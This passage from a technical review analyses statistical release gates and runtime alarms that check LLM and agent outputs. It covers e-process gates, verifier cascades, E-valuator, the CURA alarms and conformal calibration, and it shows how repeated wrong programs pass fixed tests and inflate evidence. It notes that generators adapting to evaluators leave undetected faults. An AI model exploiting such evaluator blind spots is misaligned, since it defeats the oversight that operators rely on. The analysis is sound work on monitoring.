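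*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* argues that stopping rules tuned on held-out data are unlikely to transfer, because scores develop differently across models, datasets and token limits. Cho and Sun address this problem by rebuilding the pool whenever the generator, the evaluator or the kind of task changes. This should make the p-values relevant to the new pipeline, but the gate may then release less. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide compute between generating answers and checking them, reports that stronger generators more often produce wrong answers that pass fixed tests. A pool built from a stronger model's failures might therefore contain a larger share of perfect scores. That share was 14% in the MBPP+ pool. If it rose above about 27% with η = 0.7, even a perfect score would lower the evidence, and the gate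 would abstain on every task.

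## When the bound fails

With 30 visible tests, every false release that Cho and Sun's gate made came from task 74, the problem about matching a list of words to a pattern of letters. A correct program must check that the two lists are the same length and that each word always goes with the same letter, and vice versa. Cho and Sun point out that a small set of visible tests can miss lists of different lengths, repeated sub-patterns and empty lists. All ten programs for this task were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 tests.

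### A wrong program that keeps its score

Cho and Sun present this run as an example of safe abstention at α = 0.10 because the gate released nothing. The entropy rule released the first wrong program, and the stability rule released the second. But the evidence was still growing when the run ended, so the gate abstained only because the rounds ran out. The table shows when the gate would release a wrong program that gets the same score every time.

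| Visible tests passed in every round | Factor per round | Release at α = 0.20 | Release at α = 0.10 | Release at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 1.185 | Round 10 | Round 14 | Round 18 |
| 30 of 30 | 1.559 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 7 |

A wrong program that passes every visible test would get through well within the ten-round limit.

The bound fails here because the dominance assumption does not hold. With this pool, the assumption requires that the next program have at most a 21.2% chance of passing at least 29 visible tests, whatever happened in earlier rounds. But once a generator has settled on a near miss, it is almost certain to get the same score again. On task 74, the expected factor was then close to 1.185, when it should have been at most 1, so the evidence against the null hypothesis grew even though the hypothesis was true.

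This one run is strong evidence that the assumption is false for this pipeline. If the chance had been at most 21.2% in every round, the probability of ten such scores in a row would have been at most one in 5.5 million. Even the probability of seeing such a run on any of the 30 infeasible tasks would have been below one in 180,000.

### Each infeasible task or the average one

The gate can meet its error target even if the dominance assumption fails, because the assumption is stricter than the target. The history in the assumption includes the task itself, so a gate that satisfies the assumption releases output on any given infeasible task with probability at most α. The target, P(D = 1 | F = 0) ≤ α, limits only the average over infeasible tasks.

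To see how much the two can differ, suppose that each program for an infeasible task has a fixed chance of a perfect visible score and otherwise scores no higher than anything in the pool. Suppose also that the rounds are independent given the task. The next table gives the probability of a false release within ten rounds at α = 0.10.

| Chance of a perfect score in each round | Probability of a false release |
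|---|---|
| 14% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% |

The gate can fail even when the generator is only partly stuck. At 80%, an infeasible task has almost an even chance of release.

Two pipelines can have different false-release probabilities even if 14% of all programs for infeasible tasks have perfect scores in both. If every infeasible task has the same 14% chance of a perfect score in each round, the gate almost never makes a false release. If instead 14% of infeasible tasks get perfect scores in every round and the rest never do, the gate releases a wrong program for every task in that 14%, so its false-release probability is 14%, which is above the limit.

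If only 8% of infeasible tasks were stuck in this way, the second pipeline would meet the 10% target, which would satisfy an operator who cares about the average. But for a user who submits one of the stuck tasks, the gate would release a wrong program every time, even on retries. Most of a firm's infeasible tasks could be stuck if its tasks all resemble one another.

The held-out results are somewhat reassuring about the average. None of the 30 infeasible tasks can have produced perfect scores from the start. The gate would have released a wrong program for such a task in round 4 at α = 0.20, but its only false release at that level came in round 10. At 95% confidence, such tasks therefore make up less than 9.5% of the infeasible tasks in this benchmark.

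### What the pool check can miss

Cho and Sun had a chance to notice stuck tasks earlier, when they chose the pool. That check included 88 wrong programs from ten infeasible tasks, and ten of those programs had a p-value of 0.20 or lower. A program that passes 29 of the 30 visible tests has a p-value of 0.216, so these ten programs must have passed all 30.

The pipeline also writes ten programs for each task, so all ten perfect scores could have come from a single task, although Cho and Sun do not say how they were distributed. If they did, the gate would have released a wrong program on one of the ten tasks in round 6. If each task had instead produced one perfect score, the gate would have released nothing. The check gives the same result in both cases because it pools programs across tasks.

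Results for smaller test sets make a shared fault more plausible. Cho and Sun repeated the check with 10 and with 20 visible tests, and both times the figures imply that exactly ten programs had perfect scores. Apparently no program passed the first 10 tests and then failed any of the next 20. A fault shared by the ten programs and missed by the visible tests would fit this pattern, though separate faults in several tasks could produce the same numbers.

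The average factor would not have revealed the problem either. Judging from the published counts, it was roughly 0.7 across the 88 programs, well below the permitted maximum of 1, because most programs scored badly enough to pull it down. Ten perfect scores on a task would still have multiplied that task's evidence by 85.

Pooling also makes the check look more precise than it is. If programs for the same task tend to score alike, the 88 programs provide little more information than ten independent observations. With one stuck task in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of stuck tasks runs from 0.3% to 45%. Running the gate on each of the ten tasks and counting the releases would have revealed a stuck task. This is a reason to calibrate on whole tasks rather than individual programs.

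### How much drift the bound tolerates

Cho and Sun do allow for some failure of the assumption. Their drift theorem starts from a nominal distribution of p-values under which the expected factor is at most 1. It then supposes that the real distribution on infeasible tasks stays within a total variation distance ε of the nominal one, in every round and after every history. After T rounds, the guarantee becomes

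P(D = 1 | F = 0) ≤ α(1 + Lε)^T,

where L is the largest factor that the betting function can give in one round. (Cho and Sun write M for L, although they also use M for the cap inside the betting function.)

The proof bounds how much the drift can add to the gambler's expected winnings. Shifting a share ε of the probability towards better p-values raises the expected factor in each round by at most Lε, to at most 1 + Lε. Dividing the evidence after t rounds by (1 + Lε)^t therefore gives a valid e-process. Applying Ville's inequality to this process and converting the threshold back to the original evidence gives the formula.

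In the main setting, L is about 4.06. With α = 0.10 and ten rounds, the limit on false releases rises to about 15% if ε = 0.01 and to about 63% if ε = 0.05. These limits are looser than necessary for this pool. Because the pool contains 24 perfect scores, no program's factor can exceed 1.559, and setting L to that value lowers the limits to 12% and 21%.

An operator could compensate by choosing a smaller α, but release would then require more evidence. With L = 4.06 and ε = 0.05, restoring the 10% limit would mean setting α to about 1.6%, which requires evidence of about 63. Even a pipeline whose programs were all correct would need ten perfect scores in a row to reach that threshold.

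Cho and Sun illustrate the theorem with L = 1, where the inflation is only (1 + ε)^T. But when L = 1, no factor can exceed 1, so the evidence never rises above its starting value of 1 and the gate never releases anything. Any gate that can release output needs a larger L, which makes it more sensitive to drift.

The theorem gives no useful bound for task 74. For a program that is certain to pass 29 of 30 visible tests, ε is at least 0.24, even under the nominal distribution most favorable to the gate. The formula then gives a bound above 100% for either value of L. Because ε has to cover every history, a few stuck tasks are enough to make the guarantee uninformative. The theorem is useful for slight changes that affect all tasks if the operator can estimate ε, but Cho and Sun give no method for doing so.

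### Checks with the same blind spots

The same difficulty arises when a system checks one answer several times. The theoretical paper *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, July 2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if it passes every check in a series. Suppose each check accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the checks were independent, only 0.07% of wrong answers would pass six of them.

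Han drops the assumption that all wrong answers are equally easy to catch and gives each its own chance of passing a check. The share that pass k checks is found by raising each answer's chance to the power k, then averaging the results. In one of Han's examples, the average chance is still 30%, but two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. About 3.8% of wrong answers then pass six checks, more than 50 times as many as if the verdicts were independent.

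Later checks add less and less because earlier ones have already removed the easy errors. In this example, 30% of wrong answers pass the first check, but 78% of those that pass the first five also pass the sixth. If some errors pass every check, they also limit how far checking can reduce the error rate. When half of all candidates are correct and 10% of the wrong ones always pass, at least 9% of the accepted answers are wrong, however many checks the system runs.

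Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a simulation where five checks voted on each answer. Voting at first improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers) by about 0.11, but the improvement fell to zero as the checks came to share all their errors.

A release gate that runs the same visible tests in every round is an extreme case. If the generator repeats a fault, the tests give the same result, and the later rounds add no information about whether the program is correct. The e-process still multiplies the evidence each round, because under the dominance assumption another high score counts as new evidence.

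The bound is more likely to fail when the generator adapts to the evaluator. When a model revises its work in response to test results, it fixes the faults that the tests expose but gets no feedback on the others. The faults that remain after several rounds are therefore more likely to be ones the tests miss. Training a model on the evaluator's scores can cause the same problem before the first round.

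### What an operator can do

A shorter time limit gives a stuck generator fewer chances to accumulate evidence. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) provide some support for this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write programs until one passed a set of unit tests, and counted a benefit for each correct program and a penalty for each wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts, because the tasks that needed many attempts were also the ones where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers may differ for newer ones.

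For Cho and Sun's gate at α = 0.10, a limit of up to 13 rounds prevents a false release on task 74. No limit can separate an incorrect program that always passes every visible test from a correct one that does the same, because both reach the threshold in round 6. A limit of five rounds would block both.

A stricter pool has the same weakness. With only the top 35% of failures in the pool, each score of 29 out of 30 multiplies the evidence by about 0.97, so the gate would never release anything on task 74. But a wrong program with a perfect score in every round would still reach the threshold in round 10. The pool would satisfy the dominance assumption on such a task only if every score in it were perfect. Every p-value would then be 1, and the gate would abstain on everything.

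The gate could also count a program as evidence only if it differs from the earlier ones. Comparing the text of the programs catches exact copies, but a model can easily rewrite a program and keep its fault. Comparing their outputs on a range of inputs would catch more of these rewrites, but it would also discard most of the evidence on feasible tasks, since all correct programs give the same outputs. On at least half of the tasks where the gate released output at α = 0.10, all ten programs were correct. If only the first counted, the evidence would stop at 1.559.

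Restarting the generator from scratch prevents it from copying its previous attempt, but it may still make the same mistake because the task has not changed. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, possibly in different words, in all 15 further samples. Mehta's repeated runs suggest that stronger models can do this too, since GPT-5 submitted a failing patch every time on 19 bugs. Fresh starts therefore help detect when a generator is stuck in one conversation, but agreement among them does not show that the answer is right.

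Fresh tests address the problem more directly. A program with a fault that shows up on one test in 30 has a 36% chance of passing 30 randomly chosen tests. If the gate reuses those tests, a program that passes once will pass every time, so the chance of six perfect scores in a row is also 36%. With 30 new tests in each round, the chance falls to about 0.2%. An operator who has 180 tests could get the same protection by running them all on the first program. If the fault shows up on only one test in 1,000, the program has about an 84% chance of passing even 180 new tests.

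A different kind of evaluator may find faults that more tests of the same kind would miss. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence rather than adding checks. Such a change can catch many more wrong answers, but it can also reject many correct ones. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, asked several OpenAI models to judge a seven-billion-parameter model's answers to hard mathematics problems without showing them the correct answers. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger models accepted between 5% and 9%. One of the stronger models, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones.

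Such a check naturally belongs just before release, where it runs only once per task. Its error rate has to be measured on wrong programs that the gate would otherwise release. These have already passed the visible tests several times, so they are likely to be harder to catch than the average wrong program.

Rajput and colleagues' results also show why Cho and Sun advise rebuilding the pool after a change of model. On school-level mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model's mistakes were more convincing to the same evaluator. These are single runs with older models from one company, and the three largest models did not differ clearly from one another, but the gap between the smallest and the largest is far too wide to be noise.

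Suppose an operator replaced the smaller model with the larger one but kept a pool made from all of the smaller model's failures. An accepted answer would have a p-value of about 0.12 and a factor of about 1.79, and a rejected one would have a factor of 0.406. With 55% of wrong answers accepted, the expected factor on an infeasible task would be about 1.17, above the permitted maximum of 1. Even if the rounds were independent and the generator never got stuck, the gate would release a wrong answer on about 17% of infeasible tasks within ten rounds at α = 0.10. The evidence would still shrink in most runs, because a rejection reduces it by a larger factor than an acceptance increases it.

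Stroebl and colleagues seem to have found the opposite pattern, in which programs that passed the tests were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. The two results are compatible because they concern different rates. Stroebl and colleagues measured how many accepted programs were wrong, while Rajput and colleagues measured how many wrong answers the evaluator accepted. A weak model makes so many mistakes that even if the evaluator catches most of them, the rest can form a large share of what passes. The hard-negative pool depends on how many wrong answers the evaluator accepts, so an operator cannot assume that a better generator makes an old pool safer.

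Rebuilding the pool corrects for a change of model, but it does not stop the new model from repeating a mistake within a task. An operator is unlikely to notice either problem from the evaluator's scores. When Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on corrections to the answers the evaluator had rejected, the evaluator's estimate of the remaining error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. To check whether the gate still meets its target, the operator has to send the adjudicator a sample of released outputs and new tasks the current pipeline is known to fail.

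## Calibrating on whole trajectories

An operator can avoid assumptions about individual rounds by treating each complete trajectory as one calibration case. The operator runs the pipeline to the end on every calibration task and reduces each run to a single number, such as the highest evidence it reached in any round. The rounds can depend on one another to any degree, because even a run in which ten programs in a row share a fault contributes only one number.

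Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, take this approach with agents that retrieve documents and call tools. The runs must be exchangeable, but steps within a run may depend on one another in any way. Their method limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and faulty, not the false-release probability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does something similar for two-armed robots, using the highest smoothed error score in each run. Better calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole trajectory, because later steps depend on the agent's earlier decisions (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

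### How E-valuator flags failing runs

Sadhuka and colleagues use whole trajectories to decide when to stop an agent that is heading for a wrong answer. An evaluator scores the run after each action. Their method, E-valuator, then computes a density ratio, which compares how probable the scores so far are in unsuccessful and successful runs:

M_t = p(S_1, ..., S_t | final output wrong) / p(S_1, ..., S_t | final output correct).

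If both probabilities were known exactly, M_t would be an e-process for the null hypothesis that the run will succeed. No other e-process would have a higher expected logarithm on failing runs. The method could then flag a run when M_t reached 1/α, with no further calibration.

In practice, E-valuator has to estimate the ratio. It trains a classifier for each step on half of the calibration data, usually by logistic regression, to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. Let g_t be the predicted probability of success and π the share of calibration runs that succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

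M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t · π/(1 − π).

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier estimates a 20% chance that the current run will succeed, M_t is 4 × 1.5, or 6. The scores are then six times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one.

An estimated ratio may not be a valid e-process, so E-valuator sets its threshold from the other half of the data. It sorts the highest M_t from each successful run and uses the k-th value as the threshold, choosing k by the same binomial rule as the umbrella algorithm in Neyman–Pearson classification. With confidence 1 − δ in the calibration, at most a share α of new successful runs will ever cross the threshold. This holds for any statistic, though a poor one would detect fewer failures.

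The experiments used three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of other questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The scores came from an evaluator, either Claude Haiku 3.5 or a model trained to grade reasoning steps. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the evaluators were only moderately good at telling successful runs from failing ones. In the main experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of each dataset, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

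The table gives their results on HotpotQA at α = 0.40 for E-valuator and three of the four alternatives they tested.

| Rule | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below α | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores with E-valuator's threshold procedure | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator stayed within its error limit on all six datasets at every level tested. The last rule in the table did too, but it detected fewer than half as many failures on HotpotQA, partly because it used much less of the permitted error. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of the density ratio. A 40% limit is also very lax for anyone who wants to keep the agent's good work.

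The fourth alternative rescaled the scores so that, for instance, 30% of runs with a score of 0.30 succeed, but it did not keep false alarms within the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues explain why with an example equivalent to this one. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 have a score of 0.005 and 495 of those succeed, while 1,000 have a score of 0.5 and 500 of those succeed. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a rule that flags every run scoring 0.01 or less flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, about half.

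Early stopping saved some computation. On MATH at α = 0.30, E-valuator stopped unsuccessful runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. In one setting, it used 84% of the tokens needed to run every attempt to the end, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

E-valuator's null hypothesis is that a run is successful, so its guarantee limits false alarms, not false releases. On HotpotQA at α = 0.40, it failed to flag 22% of the failing runs. An operator who released every unflagged run would release those wrong answers too. Lowering α would make this worse, because a stricter limit on false alarms means fewer flags.

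### Certified alarms for computer-use agents

The runtime alarms in *CURA* have the same limitation. Kumar and colleagues built them for the desktop agent whose feasibility screen let through seven impossible tasks. The monitor that raises them reads the agent's logs and screenshots without calling a language model. At each step, it combines six signals into a risk score, including the number of tokens written, how often the agent announces a change of approach, and whether it is still reaching new screens. The monitor subtracts 0.5 from each score and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

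The procedure chooses the threshold by starting at a high value and working down. At each value, it uses an exact binomial test to check whether the successful calibration runs give enough evidence that the false-alarm rate is at most α. It stops at the first value that fails and uses the last one that passed. This calibration gives 95% confidence that at most a fraction α of successful runs will set off the alarm. This step requires no labelled failures.

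The data came from the agent's 290 successful and 71 failed runs on OSWorld. Kumar and colleagues first measured the alarms on the same successful runs they had used to set the threshold. They then repeated the procedure 200 times, each time holding out some successful runs for testing.

| α | False alarms, calibration runs | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended | False alarms, held-out runs | Failures detected in the repeated splits |
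|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 1.9% | 24% |
| 0.10 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 5.6% | 41% |
| 0.20 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 14.0% | 56% |

The held-out false-alarm rate exceeded α in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, compared with the 5% the guarantee permits. The 6.5% isn't strong evidence against the guarantee, because a rate measured on a small test set can exceed α by chance.

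Detection was much weaker. At α = 0.10, the alarm missed 41 of the 71 failures. It caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but none of the five on word-processing and media-player tasks, where failures often ended quickly with a confident claim of success. With the same calibration runs, an alarm that only counted tokens detected almost as many failures at α = 0.05 (26.8%), but fewer at 0.10 (33.8%) and 0.20 (38.0%).

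An alarm can still help decide when to use a stronger model. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks and let Claude Opus 5 intervene whenever the α = 0.20 alarm sounded. It intervened on 38 tasks, and the agent solved 23 of the 70. The agent also solved 23 when Opus 5 planned every task from the start. Luck on a second attempt could explain 13 of the successes in each group, so either kind of help may have added less than these totals suggest.

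They also tried an e-process as the alarm. At α = 0.10, its false-alarm rate was 9.7%, which is within the limit. It sounded earlier but detected fewer failures.

### Reversing the test

Exchanging E-valuator's two hypotheses, as Sadhuka and colleagues suggest, bounds the release rate for wrong final outputs. To bound the false-release probability instead, the labels also have to change from the correctness of the output to the feasibility of the task. The procedure is then as follows:

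1. Draw calibration tasks at random from the expected workload. Label each one feasible or infeasible, and record a trajectory of all T_max rounds for each.
2. Split the tasks at random into two groups. In the first, train a classifier for each round to estimate g_t, the probability that a task with these scores is feasible. Let π be the share of feasible tasks in this group, and define M_t = g_t/(1 − g_t) · (1 − π)/π, so that a high value now favours release.
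3. For each of the n infeasible tasks in the second group, record the highest M_t over all rounds.
4. Sort these maxima from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold c, choosing k by the same binomial rule as E-valuator. If no k qualifies, c is infinite and the gate never releases anything.
5. On a new task, release the current candidate as soon as M_t exceeds c, and abstain if that has not happened by T_max.

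The gate releases output on a task exactly when the highest M_t over the full run would exceed c. If the false-release probability were above α, c would be below the 1 − α quantile of these maxima for infeasible tasks. At least k of the n calibration maxima would then be below that quantile, and step 4 keeps the probability of this at or below δ.

The false-release probability is then at most α with confidence 1 − δ, if new infeasible tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. The bound applies to the average over infeasible tasks, so the risk on an individual task can exceed α.

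Runs must also be independent. Running 30 infeasible tasks ten times each does not provide 300 independent cases, because runs on the same task are likely to have similar maxima. Tasks from the same software project can have this problem to a lesser degree.

### How many infeasible tasks the threshold needs

The largest calibration maximum is the highest threshold available. It qualifies only if (1 − α)^n, the chance that all n maxima lie below the value that c must reach, is at most δ. This gives

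n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The table gives this minimum for 95% confidence in the calibration (δ = 0.05), along with the number needed before the threshold can drop below the largest maximum.

| α | Threshold is the largest maximum | Second largest | Third largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 tasks | 46 tasks | 61 tasks |
| 0.05 | 59 tasks | 93 tasks | 124 tasks |
| 0.01 | 299 tasks | 473 tasks | 628 tasks |

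These numbers cover only the infeasible tasks used to set the threshold. Training the classifier requires separate infeasible tasks, so splitting them evenly between the two uses doubles the number needed. In the final MBPP+ set, 17% of tasks were infeasible. At that rate, an operator would need to label about 345 tasks for α = 0.10 and about 3,550 for α = 0.01. The original direction of the test requires fewer labeled tasks for a capable agent because successful runs are plentiful. Kumar and colleagues had 290 successes and 71 failures.

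An operator with fewer tasks can settle for a weaker guarantee. *ENCP* (2026), which calibrates agents that navigate by following instructions, uses k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a release gate, this rule would need only nine infeasible tasks at α = 0.10. With 30 tasks, the threshold would be the 28th-smallest maximum, and the average false-release probability would be at most 3/31, or 9.7%. That average is taken over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The chance that the set actually drawn gives a true false-release rate above 10% could be as high as 41%.

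Without the small correction in that formula, even the average false-release probability can exceed the limit. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction and calls the resulting error level approximate. With 30 tasks, the uncorrected threshold would be the 27th maximum, and the average could be as high as 4/31, or 12.9%.

### The same procedure on MBPP+

The threshold procedure works with any statistic, so an operator can keep the evidence E_t from the hard-negative pool and replace only the threshold of 1/α. This also removes the need for a classifier. In Cho and Sun's final set, the evidence peaked at 5.47 for task 74 and never reached 5 for the other 29 infeasible tasks. With α = 0.10 and 95% confidence, the threshold for 30 tasks is the highest peak, so the gate would release output when the evidence exceeds 5.47 instead of when it reaches 10.

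A run with perfect visible scores from the start would then release output in round 4 instead of round 6, and task 598 would do so in round 5 instead of round 7. Judging from the published results at thresholds of 5 and 10, the gate would release output on 77% to 80% of feasible tasks, so the main gain is speed. At α = 0.05, 30 tasks are too few for the gate to ever release anything.

The lower threshold doesn't depend on the dominance assumption, which task 74 appears to violate. If the 30 tasks are a random sample and the operator fixed everything else beforehand, the false-release probability is at most 9.5% at 95% confidence. Testing the original threshold of 10 on the same tasks gave the same limit. Both results are weaker because several betting exponents were compared on these tasks.

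Suppose one of the 30 infeasible tasks had produced wrong programs with perfect visible scores in all ten rounds. Its evidence would have reached 85, the highest value possible with this pool and betting function. No new trajectory could exceed it, so the gate would abstain on every task, including those with ten correct programs. The density ratio would give the same result as long as a higher score never lowers M_t.

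This outcome correctly reflects an evaluator that is too weak for the target. The wrong programs have the same scores as ten correct ones, so any rule that uses only scores and releases the correct programs must release the wrong ones too. One such task in 30 is compatible with a true share of up to 14.9%, which is too high to certify a 10% limit. Cho and Sun's original gate would have released the wrong program in round 6, with no sign that its assumption had failed.

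The small sample also contributes to the problem. If 5% of infeasible tasks had perfect scores throughout, releasing output on all of them would be within the 10% limit. Yet a sample of 30 infeasible tasks would contain at least one such task 79% of the time, and the gate would then release nothing. The threshold tolerates one such task in a sample of 46 and four in a sample of 100, but a sample of 100 would still contain five or more 56% of the time. Adding visible tests that expose the wrong programs could solve the problem with far fewer calibration tasks than enlarging the sample would require.

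### Choosing between the pool and whole trajectories

The two approaches differ mainly in what the operator has to assume. The hard-negative pool relies on the dominance assumption, which collecting more data cannot make true. Whole-trajectory calibration requires that calibration tasks and new tasks come from the same distribution, which random sampling from the actual workload can ensure for a while. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists ways to violate this requirement, such as hand-picking difficult cases for calibration or letting someone choose new queries after seeing the calibration set.

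If the pool's assumption holds, the pool's guarantee is stronger because it covers each infeasible task separately. It also works at any α without requiring more infeasible tasks, although a low α may leave the gate unable to release anything within the time limit. Whole-trajectory calibration guarantees only the average over infeasible tasks, with a small chance δ that the calibration set was misleading.

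The pool is also easier to fill, since one task can supply several wrong candidates and they need no feasibility labels. A whole trajectory from an infeasible task contributes only one number, though the pipeline must generate ten candidates to produce it and may need further runs to label the task.

Both gates can release output before the final round without weakening their guarantees. With whole-trajectory calibration, the guarantee covers only as many rounds as the calibration runs had. An operator can lower the round limit afterwards, because the highest evidence value over fewer rounds cannot be larger. Raising the limit from ten rounds to twenty requires new calibration runs, because the evidence on an infeasible task may keep rising. The pool's bound covers any number of rounds, but only while the dominance assumption holds.

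After a model update, neither calibration can be trusted. When Kumar and colleagues replaced only the planner in their desktop agent, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. Opoku and Banahene address gradual changes in the workload by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. They also compute an effective sample size, which falls when a few runs have most of the weight. A gate calibrated at α = 0.10 on 100 infeasible tasks would have little support if the effective sample size fell below 29.

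A better model can also shrink the calibration set. If an operator has 40 infeasible tasks and the new pipeline solves half of them, only 20 remain, and α = 0.10 at 95% confidence requires at least 29. Tasks that the old pipeline solved but the new one fails can fill the gap. If there are fewer than nine of these, the gate must stop releasing output until the operator finds enough new infeasible tasks. The operator must draw new tasks at random, because tasks chosen for looking hard may produce lower scores than the convincing failures that occur in use.

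## Bounding the error rate among released answers

A limit on false releases requires labelled infeasible tasks, which are slow to collect. Most research on abstention avoids them by bounding the selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. An operator can estimate this risk by checking only answers that the system would release, but the result depends on the mix of tasks.

### Chow's rule and the risk–coverage curve

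In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to classify an unclear one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, d for a refusal and 0 for a correct answer. An answer with probability e of being wrong has an average penalty of e, so the machine should answer when e is at most d. If the penalty for a wrong answer is five times the penalty for a refusal, d is 0.2 and the machine should answer when the probability of being correct is at least 80%.

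With a lower d, the pipeline releases fewer answers, and fewer of them are wrong. In an invented example, 1,000 questions fall into four equal groups, with error probabilities of 1%, 5%, 15% and 30%.

| Cost of a refusal | Groups answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | First | 25% | 1% |
| 0.10 | First two | 50% | 3% |
| 0.20 | First three | 75% | 7% |
| 0.40 | All four | 100% | 12.75% |

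A plot of selective risk against coverage is called a risk–coverage curve. A confidence score that ranks answers better gives a lower curve.

Chow's rule needs a penalty for each outcome and the true probability of error. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note that these penalties are often hard to set, for instance when a self-driving car must decide whether to hand control back to the driver. Their method lets the user cap the selective risk, then looks for the highest coverage under that cap. It needs only a score that ranks answers by confidence.

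A cap on the average error rate can allow answers that Chow's rule would refuse. With a 10% cap, the system in the example could answer the first three groups and also 112 questions from the fourth, where each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the safer answers keep the average within the cap.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 calibration answers. At one confidence threshold, the system would release 200 of them, and 6 of those are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. The exact 95% upper limit is the rate b at which six or fewer errors in 200 would occur only 5% of the time:

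Σ (from j = 0 to 6) C(200, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(200 − j) = 0.05.

The solution is 5.8%, so the operator can certify a limit of 6% but not one of 5%.

This calculation is valid for a threshold chosen before looking at the errors. An operator who tries ten thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes has ten chances to be misled. Dividing the 5% by ten corrects for this, but the upper limit for six errors in 200 then rises to 7.6%.

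Geifman and El-Yaniv sort the calibration cases by confidence and run a binary search. If the upper limit at the current threshold is below the target, the search moves to a more permissive threshold; otherwise, it moves to a stricter one. With 1,000 cases the search takes ten steps, so they divide the permitted failure probability by ten.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. About 5,000 images were used to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. The permitted failure probability was 0.1%.

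| Target | Upper limit found | Error on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, they guaranteed a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

The proof treats the threshold at each step as fixed in advance, but the search chooses each one based on the errors found in earlier steps. With 1,000 cases, a ten-step search can end at almost any of 1,000 thresholds, so dividing by ten may not be enough.

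*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, explicitly accounts for the search over candidate thresholds. It tests the null hypothesis that each threshold's error rate exceeds the cap, and it limits the probability of certifying any unsafe threshold. For six errors in 200 and a cap of 6%, the p-value is 0.041. If the operator sets that limit at 5% and divides it equally among ten candidates, each needs a p-value of 0.005 or lower, so this threshold is not certified.

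The operator can avoid dividing the 5% among the thresholds by testing them in order from the strictest and stopping at the first failure, as Kumar and colleagues did for their alarms. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the operator would certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passed its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The threshold with a p-value of 0.041 then passes if every stricter one did.

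The first threshold tested cannot be too strict. If it releases only 40 calibration answers, the upper limit on the error rate is 7.2% even when all 40 are correct. That exceeds a 6% cap, so testing stops immediately. The first threshold has to release at least 49 calibration answers to meet that cap.

### Versions for language models

Several methods apply these ideas to text that a language model has generated, but they do not all give the same guarantee.

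COIN is the method closest to the worked example. It scores the model's uncertainty about each question, computes exact binomial limits on the error rate of calibration answers, and uses the most permissive uncertainty threshold whose limit is below the target. Like any search over thresholds, it needs to correct for testing more than one.

LEC first rewrites the cap on selective risk as a linear constraint. Let A be 1 if the system releases an answer and 0 if not, and let W be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if not. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of A(W − α) is at most zero. With α = 10%, each released wrong answer adds 0.9 to the total and each released correct answer subtracts 0.1, so nine correct answers offset one wrong one. This constraint is easier to work with than selective risk itself, which is a ratio whose denominator also changes with the threshold.

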